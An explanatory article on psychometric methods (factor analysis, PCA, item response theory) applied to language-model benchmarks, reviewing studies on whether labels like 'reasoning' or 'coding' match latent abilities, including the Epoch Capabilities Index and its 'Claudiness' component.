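# Do benchmark task labels match the latent abilities that explain model performance?

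## Labels, scores and latent abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers test many AI models, mostly large language models, on the same benchmark and compare the scores. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, so leaderboards and technical reports group them by task labels such as "reasoning", "coding", "knowledge" and "safety". Readers then tend to take a high score under "coding" as evidence that the model has a coding ability separate from its general strength.

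Companies choose products based on that reading of the scores, and legislators have begun to rely on it too. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The article lists benchmarks among the tools for assessing those capabilities.

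A task label records what the task is meant to test, but the differences between models may not follow those labels. Mathematics and coding scores might rise and fall together so closely that the two labels describe a single quantity, or two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" might rank the same models in different orders. Psychologists have long faced this problem with human tests, and many of the statistical methods for studying it in AI come from their work.

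Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures a construct, an attribute that the investigator postulates and expects the scores to reflect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea for cases where no outside criterion settles what a test measures. An employer can check a typing test against typing at work, but nothing comparable exists for anxiety or reasoning, so the investigator has to ask "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

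Many benchmark builders have not established what their benchmarks measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% define what they measure. 47.8% measure something with no agreed definition, and 61.2% measure something with sub-components. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites the same review as finding that 53.4% of 445 benchmarks come with some evidence of construct validity.

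### From a table of scores to factors

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The correlation between two columns is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far models that score high on one benchmark also score high on the other. It doesn't depend on the benchmarks' average difficulty, so a benchmark on which models score between 80% and 90% can correlate perfectly with one on which they score between 5% and 10%. When all or nearly all pairs of columns correlate positively, the pattern is called a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found one in human test scores in 1904 and proposed a single general ability to explain it.

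Factor analysis turns that kind of proposal into a model. In the notation that Kearns uses,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, f is the list of its standings on k latent abilities (with k smaller than p), and L is a grid of loadings, one for each pairing of a benchmark with an ability. The term e holds whatever the abilities leave over. Some of that is noise, and some is peculiar to one benchmark, such as odd wording, an unusual output format or wrong answers in the key.

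Analysts can't observe f or L directly, but they can observe the correlations between benchmark scores, which depend on the loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and the scores are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single shared factor imply a correlation of 0.72. The software searches for loadings whose implied correlations are close to the observed ones. Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading freely, while confirmatory factor analysis fixes some at zero in advance, for instance by letting coding benchmarks load only on a coding factor. The analyst then checks how well the restricted model fits the data.

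Principal component analysis (PCA) resembles factor analysis but is used to answer a different question. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Kearns shows that PCA amounts to a factor model with the error term e set to zero, so it treats all variance as shared. Zhu prefers factor analysis for validity questions because a principal component mixes what benchmarks have in common with what is specific to one of them.

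### Four benchmarks, two labels

A small example illustrates most of the later difficulties. Suppose that benchmarks M1 and M2 are labeled "mathematics", C1 and C2 are labeled "coding", and scores correlate at 0.79 between benchmarks with the same label and 0.68 between benchmarks with different labels. These are the median correlations that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found within and across its benchmark categories.

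| | M1 | M2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| M2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| C1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| C2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Each of the four benchmarks contributes a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. PCA splits this total among four components, and the variance each component captures is its eigenvalue.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
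|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks added up | 1 + 0.79 + 2 × 0.68 = 3.15 | 79% |
| Mathematics minus coding | 1 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.43 | 11% |
| M1 minus M2 | 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 | 5% |
| C1 minus C2 | 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 | 5% |

Although one dimension dominates, the labels still carry real information. The 11% understates how far apart models can be on the contrast, because variances are squared quantities. In standard deviations, the spread of models along "mathematics minus coding" is 37% of their spread along the overall sum. A buyer choosing a coding model from several of about equal overall strength is choosing based on that contrast.

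The example also shows the effect of PCA's missing error term. Each benchmark shares all but 0.21 of its variance with the other benchmark under the same label. Without an error term, PCA has to include this unshared variance in the components. It makes up 0.21 of the contrast's 0.43, almost half, and the labels account for the other 0.22.

### How many factors, and which ones

An analyst who does not know the labels has to decide how many factors the table supports, usually with parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. The software generates many random tables of the same size, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue in the real table exceeds what chance produces, typically the 95th percentile of the random values. With twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, Zhu obtained a first eigenvalue of 9.53 against a random threshold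 of 1.79. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept one factor.

Parallel analysis would also keep one factor in the four-benchmark example. Four unrelated benchmarks would have eigenvalues near 1, and the contrast between the two labels has an eigenvalue of only 0.43. With two benchmarks per label, that eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the correlation within a label is more than twice the correlation across labels, which is a demanding condition. The number of factors kept also depends on the number of benchmarks. With ten benchmarks under each label and the same correlations, the contrast's eigenvalue rises to 1.31, which is above the chance level in a table of several thousand models. So when there are few benchmarks, a one-factor result from parallel analysis is weak evidence that the labels don't reflect distinct abilities.

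An analyst can also propose a structure and use fit indices to measure how well it fits the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the structure fits than a model in which no benchmarks correlate. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the number of parameters in the structure, and is 0 for a perfect fit. By the conventions that Kearns lists, fit is acceptable with a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10, and excellent with a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

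These can disagree with each other as well. A single factor fitted to the four-benchmark table implies a correlation of about 0.72 for every pair, when the true values are 0.79 and 0.68. In a large sample its CFI would be about 0.94, which is acceptable, and its RMSEA about 0.30, which is terrible. (RMSEA runs high when a model has very few correlations to fit.)

Nor does good fit single out one structure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted six rival structures to items from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark did worst, with an RMSEA of 0.09. One general factor reached 0.06. Three richer structures tied at 0.05:

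- correlated benchmark factors
- a hierarchy with a general factor on top
- a bifactor model, in which each item depends on the general factor and on one narrower factor unrelated to it

A bifactor model whose narrow factors may correlate had the best fit (0.04) but was among the worst at predicting held-out responses. It scored 0.77 at telling passes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 for the plain bifactor model and 0.90 for the single-factor model.

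Knowing the number of factors does not determine what the factors are. Any set of factors can be rotated, which means replacing them with mixtures of the originals and adjusting the loadings so that the implied correlations stay exactly the same. The following three sets of two factors all reproduce the four-benchmark table without error.

| Choice of factors | Loadings of M1 and M2 | Loadings of C1 and C2 | Correlation between factors |
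|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level, contrast | 0.86, 0.23 | 0.86, −0.23 | 0 |
| Mostly mathematics, mostly coding | 0.77, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.77 | 0 |
| Purely mathematics, purely coding | 0.89, 0 | 0, 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the top row, one factor accounts for 93% of the variance the benchmarks share, while in the middle row each factor accounts for half. Both figures come from the same data, but reporting one or the other would give readers opposite impressions. A bifactor model also fits, with loadings of 0.82 on a general factor and 0.33 on a factor for the benchmark's own label.

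Analysts choose a rotation for its readability, preferring one where each benchmark loads heavily on few factors, and by whether they think the abilities should be allowed to correlate. Zhu used an oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, because forcing strongly correlated factors to be independent would spread their shared variance across several axes. That choice is sensible, but the correlations among benchmark scores don't determine it. Readers can compare the percentage of variance that a "general factor" explains across reports only if each report states its rotation.

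### From benchmarks to single items

A benchmark total hides which questions a model got right. Item response theory (IRT) works at that lower level. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above. Take an item with b = 1 and a = 2. A model with θ = 0.5 passes it with probability 0.27, and a model with θ = 1.5 with probability 0.73. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the two probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.56, and the item would hardly tell the models apart. For multiple-choice items a third parameter adds a floor for lucky guesses. Epoch AI uses the same idea one level up in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability on which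 whole benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope.

If a model passes most items in one category and fails most in another, the categories may measure different abilities or the same ability at different difficulties. IRT can separate these explanations, which raw scores cannot do. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) make this point about a safety benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, where they treat the benchmark's categories as hypotheses about what the items measure. They use a version of the formula with several abilities, estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, and then check whether extra abilities improve predictions of responses not used in the fit. They also distinguish the construct, which is the attribute someone intends to measure, from the latent dimension, which is the axis the software estimates from responses and may not match the construct.

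### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have names for the two ways in which labels can fail to match attributes. The jingle fallacy is giving one name to two different things, and the jangle fallacy is giving two names to one thing. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

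Reading tests provide a clear example of jingle. Two widely used subtests are both called "reading comprehension", but *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports correlations between them of only 0.21 and 0.15 in two samples of average to very skilled readers. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives "grit" and "conscientiousness" as an example of jangle.

AI benchmarks easily produce jingles, where the same label is used for different things, because builders work independently and use the same few words. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool that retrieves benchmark items by topic. For "solving puzzles", it retrieved a question about counting the objects to the right of a pencil on a desk, where one of the objects was a puzzle, and a request for help from somebody who had never done a crossword. It is hard to say what an average score across items like these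 would measure.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the standard defence against both fallacies. Tests of the same attribute should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with tests of something else (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but its sense-of-humour subtest correlated 0.40 with a vocabulary subtest from a test of general mental alertness.

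Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines some content with some method, and that scores vary with both. Method variance, the part due to question format or scoring procedure, can be large in language models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models the same 200 pattern-completion puzzles twice, once with eight options and once with a free answer. Without the options, GPT-5 rose from 0.540 correct to 0.605, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.560 to 0.385. With 200 items, sampling error could explain the small gap between the two models on multiple choice, but not Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 17.5 points.

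Questionnaires allow a sharper measurement of the same problem. Personality inventories contain forward-keyed statements, where agreement indicates more of a trait, and reverse-keyed statements, where it indicates less. A respondent's average agreement can be modeled as b + θ for the forward statements and b − θ for the reverse statements, where θ is the trait and b is response bias, a tendency to agree regardless of content. If θ and b are uncorrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so it is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in response bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this to a 300-item inventory and found that humans differed mainly in the trait, while language models differed mainly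 in response bias. A factor analyst who looked only at the models' answers to forward-keyed items would have found a plausible factor and mistaken response bias for the trait.

### Differences between models, and what lies inside them

Factor analysis describes how the models in a particular population differ. If they all wrote grammatical English equally well, no grammar factor would appear, even if their benchmark scores depended heavily on grammar. A different population may therefore yield different factors.

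Pooling models from different generations can turn a weak correlation between scores into a strong one. Suppose that, among models of one generation, mathematics and coding scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. Now pool several generations whose average level rises equally on both, which adds 3 to each variance and to the covariance. The correlation becomes (0.2 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.8. Both figures are correct, but 0.2 is the relevant one for a buyer comparing today's models, since 0.8 mostly reflects the field's progress across generations.

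Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population. Developers release the models that did well in internal tests, the set of models changes quickly, and design choices such as parameter count affect most scores at once, which has no counterpart in human testing. Hardy and colleagues add that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. Four thousand leaderboard rows therefore provide far fewer independent observations, and the factors disproportionately reflect the model family with the most copies.

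A factor also need not correspond to any mechanism inside a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unlike tasks, and raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each, but they improve all of them together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, but the effects of training a model on only one thing would be very different.

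Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether this gap is a defect. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that language models cannot yet meet this standard, since research on their internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours and none that robustly maps onto reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben also considers an inferential account, which concerns whether the evidence supports a given use of a score, but finds it of little help in working out what the construct is. He recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. "Reasoning" is then a legitimate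 name if the scores behave as the network predicts. This is easier to show than the existence of a reasoning module, but a label can still fail the test, because the network must specify that some correlations are high and others low.

### Three tests of a match

A task label matches a latent ability to the extent that three things hold.

1. Benchmarks under one label share something beyond the general factor. In the four-benchmark example, M1 and M2 still correlate 0.34 among models with the same standing on the bifactor model's general factor. A common answer format could produce that figure as well as a common ability, so the evidence is better when the benchmarks use different methods.
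2. Benchmarks under different labels come apart. The mathematics and coding factors in the example correlate 0.86. A model's standing on one leaves about a quarter of the variance in the other open, which is some separation, though not much.
3. The named ability can be predicted or changed separately. A coding factor should improve forecasts of an unseen coding benchmark beyond what the general factor achieves, or training on code should move coding scores more than it moves the rest. The example has no answer here, because a table of correlations cannot show what an intervention would do.

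A label can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhu found that four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work did not form their own factor under the retention rule set before the analysis. Yet several factors predicted held-out scores on those benchmarks better than a single index did. The gain was modest and appeared with linear prediction methods, while the single index predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The gain also appeared on the other eight benchmarks in the set, so it is evidence that the scores have more than one dimension, not that there is a distinct economic ability.

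## Factor analyses that start without categories

An exploratory factor analysis uses task labels only at the end. The analyst gives the software a table of scores, decides how many factors to keep, and then looks at which benchmarks load on which factor. If the labels match latent abilities, benchmarks with the same label should load on the same factor. Researchers have run such analyses on language models since 2023, variously reporting one, three or eight factors.

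### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed public scores from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. The scores covered 27 tasks and 29 models, including versions of GPT-3 and models from Cohere and Anthropic. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Using a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity, the team identified three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Together, the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

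The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this from such a small sample, because they had data from 29 language models to estimate the 105 free parameters in a three-factor model of 27 tasks. As a check, they ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples and assigns each task to at most one factor. It also produced three factors. The table shows HELM's labels beside the results for eight of the tasks.

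| Task | HELM's label | Bayesian factor (loading) | Loadings in the first analysis: reasoning, comprehension, language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reasoning | Reasoning (0.87) | 0.96, 0.04, 0.02 |
| BBQ (questions that invite stereotypes) | Bias | Reasoning (1.06) | 1.01, −0.02, −0.06 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | Question answering | Reasoning (1.00) | 1.03, −0.15, −0.06 |
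| CivilComments (spotting toxic comments) | Toxicity classification | Reasoning (0.67) | 0.83, 0.11, 0.05 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Question answering | Comprehension (0.93) | −0.04, 0.88, 0.21 |
| bAbI (deductions from short stories) | Reasoning | Comprehension (0.69) | 0.40, 0.44, 0.35 |
| Dyck (closing nested brackets) | Reasoning | Comprehension (0.59) | 0.28, 0.25, 0.45 |
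| LSAT (law school admission questions) | Reasoning | None | 0.46, 0.02, −0.09 |

HELM labels eight of the 27 tasks as reasoning, and the Bayesian analysis places five of them on the reasoning factor. Four of the nine tasks on that factor have other labels. The question-answering tasks also split, with six on the comprehension factor and two on the reasoning factor. Some of these placements are uncertain, because in the first analysis bAbI loads almost equally on comprehension and reasoning, and Dyck loads most on language modeling.

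One label did match a single factor, which consisted of all four language-modeling tasks. But HELM scores most of them by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and scores tasks with other labels by the model's answers. The shared scoring method could have produced that factor even if language modeling is not a separate ability.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ and TruthfulQA load on reasoning because a model has to work out the answer instead of relying on stored associations. The loadings could also reflect how far two OpenAI models outscored the rest. In the published factor scores, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 score 3.11 and 3.58 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scores above 1.04. Those two models account for about 78% of the factor's variance, so any task on which they did far better than the other 27 would load on "reasoning", whatever its content.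 The language-modeling factor has a similar problem, because one small model, text-ada-001, accounts for more than half of its variance.

### One factor from 1,232 models

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Their scores covered 60 subtests: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ilić dropped the subtests on which too many models were guessing, leaving 22, nearly all of them MMLU subjects.

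The remaining subtests correlated at 0.84 on average, and one factor explained 85% of the variance. The root mean square residual, roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and the ones the factor model implies, was only 0.02. One factor also explained 85% of the variance among 88 models on ten subtests from GLUE, an older set of language tasks.

Parallel analysis had suggested two factors for the larger table. Ilić rejected the second because it correlated 0.8 with the first, raised the explained variance only to 87%, and was the main factor only for TruthfulQA. Rejecting it was defensible, but it removed the one sign that a task label might matter. TruthfulQA had the lowest loading on the general factor, 0.57, so that factor explained only about a third of its variance. Most MMLU subjects loaded above 0.9.

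Ilić also drew random pairs of ten-subtest batteries with no subtest in common and found that their general factors correlated at 0.99. This is limited evidence that the factor does not depend on the choice of tests, because 57 of the 60 subtests came from MMLU and shared one answer format. The check therefore mostly compared one part of MMLU with another. The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because such leaderboards contain many near-copies of the same models.

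Later analyses with more varied benchmarks still found one dominant factor, though a somewhat weaker one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a follow-up by Ilić and Gignac in which the general factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 current models on ten benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

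A loading of 0.76 still leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained, and the benchmark can share some of that variance with specific other benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyzed data from two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that a single general factor described the scores, but pairs of benchmarks remained correlated after the analysis accounted for that factor. In the newer version, most of these extra correlations involved MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

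### Eight factors from 60 models

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, assembled a much more varied set of tasks. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, including summarization, dialogue, legal and medical questions and mathematics. Each model answered every task under three different prompts, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the open-ended answers. The team used principal axis factoring, the same form of factor analysis that Ilić and Haznitrama and colleagues chose. They kept eight factors:

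- general language understanding
- entailment and bias
- long-document comprehension
- truthful instruction following
- specialist question answering
- social and ethical judgment
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

To name the factors, the researchers gave GPT and DeepSeek models a list of the tasks that loaded most strongly on each one, with short descriptions, and asked for a skill name. They then edited the suggestions. Different prompts and naming models gave consistent answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but a language model asked to name a skill will produce a name even if the tasks have no skill in common.

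The evidence for some of the factor names is weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, for CivilComments, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance in that task's scores. MMLU loads 0.64 on "entailment and bias", though it tests neither. The top scorers on "graduate-level reasoning" are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open chatbot that few people would expect to do well at such reasoning.

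The rotation probably explains the chatbot's position. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which forces factors to be uncorrelated, so a high score on one factor doesn't predict a model's level on the others. Ilić had avoided varimax because it prevents a general factor from appearing. The one-factor and eight-factor results are therefore not fully comparable.

Maimon and colleagues' rule for keeping factors also tended to produce a high number. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to explain 85% of the variance. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance. The noise is smaller in a table with strong real correlations, but a fixed cutoff of 1 doesn't correct for it, whereas parallel analysis does. In Ilić's data, a single factor would have met the 85% target.

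The eight-factor solution held up well when the data changed. Removing 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. The factors also explained at least 62% of the variance in every task. So they reflect something regular about these scores, but it may not be a set of skills. Maimon and colleagues report that the tasks in most factors cluster by output format, with classification tasks dominating three factors and tasks with written answers dominating another three. In this study the format also determined who graded the answer, so a stable factor could reflect the grading method.

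The factors did not always match the task labels. MNLI and QNLI, two GLUE tests of whether one text follows from another, loaded on different factors. A summarization task and a mathematics task loaded on the same factor, "precision and fidelity". The team attributes this grouping to the exactness both tasks require.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The studies so far needed a fairly complete table of scores. Most real tables are missing many scores, because developers stop running old benchmarks and the newest ones have few results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles these gaps by assuming a single ability from the start. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how it links 41 benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original framework, which gives each model one capability number and each benchmark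 one difficulty number.

The current version applies the two-parameter IRT formula to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, which replaces θ, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The expected score is 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

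The software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each. Random variation around an expected score shrinks toward both ends of the scale. For example, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% would correspond to 6 points at 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index. The method does not use release dates or computing budgets.

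The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. With the slopes above, a model at 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI would barely distinguish between models at that level.

The evidence that general capability is a single dimension is that models' ECI values reproduce their actual scores well. A high ECI does not show this, because the index would assign each model a single number even if there were several abilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

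### General capability and "Claudiness"

To look for further dimensions, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The analysis included only benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights to a wide mix of benchmarks. The weight was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark.

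Parallel analysis showed that the second component was borderline significant and the rest were within the range of noise. The second component gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The analyst first read it as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who looked at the same list said the pattern described Claude.

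The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest all came from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. "Anthropic versus OpenAI" would therefore fit about as well as "Claudiness," and neither name is a task label. The component contrasts agentic work with a mixture of vision and mathematics, which makes more sense as a reflection of one company's priorities than as an ability. Epoch AI counts the component as slight evidence for its "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately.

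A larger extension of the index found four axes. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) lets each model have four abilities, includes groups of humans as additional test-takers, and names each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

- "fluid intelligence", from ARC-AGI and similar puzzles
- "scientific knowledge and reasoning", from GPQA, FrontierMath and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge
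- "agentic capabilities", from long software and office tasks
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering benchmarks

These axes depend on two assumptions as well as the scores. Only 6% of the table had entries, and repeated runs of the software produced two different sets of axes. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers assumed that expert humans are at least as good as ordinary ones on every skill, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. "Legacy QA" is also doubtful as an ability, because the benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024. The axis may instead reflect the age of the data.

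### Why the counts differ

The table puts the main exploratory analyses side by side. Its last column mixes several kinds of measure because the studies report different ones.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Factors kept | Variance explained | Fit or strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Maximum likelihood | 3 | 82% | CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26 |
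| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 85% | Residual 0.02 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | 8 | About 85% (target) | At most 38% of any task unexplained |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 75% | All loadings above 0.76 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 onward | PCA | 1, perhaps 2 | About 50% (first component) | Second component borderline |

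Factor analysis can find a factor only if several of the benchmarks depend on it. Ilić's benchmarks came mostly from one exam, which left little room for a second factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used an even narrower set of 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the first component explained 95% of the variance across ten models. Adding unusual tests makes room for more factors. Haznitrama and colleagues gave some models a visual pattern-completion test, and its scores correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison included only six models, so it is at most a hint of a separate ability, but their analysis of ten standard benchmarks, which found one factor, could not have detected such an ability.

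The percentage of variance explained also depends on whether the analyst uses benchmark totals or single items. Totals average out the noise in single items, which raises the correlations. *BenchScope* (2026) applied PCA to single items from two coding benchmarks. The first component explained 50.5% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, and 16.5% on BigCodeBench, where they write shorter programs. These item-level figures are not comparable with Ilić's 85%. The gap between the two benchmarks suggests that tests labelled "coding" can differ considerably in internal structure, though different sets of models may account for part of the gap.

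The range of models matters just as much. Pooling weak and strong models tends to strengthen the general factor, and *BenchScope* adds that the meaning of a component changes with the models included. On BigCodeBench, the second component separated models specialized in code from general-purpose ones, a contrast that would disappear without the specialists. Conversely, the four-axis index shows that including humans can add a contrast. Most humans score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so a single scale cannot represent both patterns.

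Krakauer tried to track how the mix of models affects the results over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models specialized in reasoning had begun to break up the general factor. Four models provide almost no evidence for this, because with so few models the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance, even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

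Saturation can produce extra factors even when only one ability exists. For example, two noise-free benchmarks could depend on exactly the same ability and both have the slope of ARC-AGI, with difficulties of 130 and 160. Six models, with capabilities of 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, could be tested on both.

| Capability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier benchmark | 11% | 50% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
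| Harder benchmark | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 50% | 89% |

The correlation between the two rows is only 0.56, although both benchmarks put the models in the same order, because the easier benchmark separates the weak models and the harder one separates the strong. In a table with many easy and many hard benchmarks, the easy ones would correlate best with each other, and an analyst could mistake the difference in difficulty for two kinds of ability. Using ranks instead of percentages mostly removes this problem. Ilić used rank correlations, and Zhu found that replacing the scores with ranks or with log-odds (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong) only increased the first factor's share.

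Some published factors seem to group tasks by difficulty rather than subject. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks and 19 models, the second component separated GSM8K and the short coding problems of HumanEval from MATH and GPQA. Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But GSM8K and MATH are both mathematics benchmarks, and the most obvious difference between them is that MATH is harder. Maimon and colleagues similarly found that easy tasks, on which most models do well, were grouped under the factor "general language understanding" regardless of subject.

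The analyses also handled missing scores differently. Krakauer's full table had 42% of its cells filled, and the five-benchmark analysis used only the 19 models with complete results. Epoch AI instead filled in each missing score with an average from the five models with the most similar results, giving more weight to closer matches. This keeps more models in the analysis, but the filled-in scores repeat patterns already in the data. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so this method could have enlarged the "Claudiness" component. Repeating the analysis with a different way of filling the gaps would show how much.

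Researchers then have to name the factors, and each study has grouped TruthfulQA differently. The benchmark was designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Burnell and colleagues found that it loaded on a reasoning factor at 1.00. In Ilić's data it had the weakest relationship to general ability and almost formed a factor of its own. Maimon and colleagues placed a version with written answers under truthful instruction following. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and only safety benchmarks, put it on a factor with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The benchmark had the same label in every study, but the models, the other tests and sometimes the answer format differed.

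## Tests of whether named categories form separate factors

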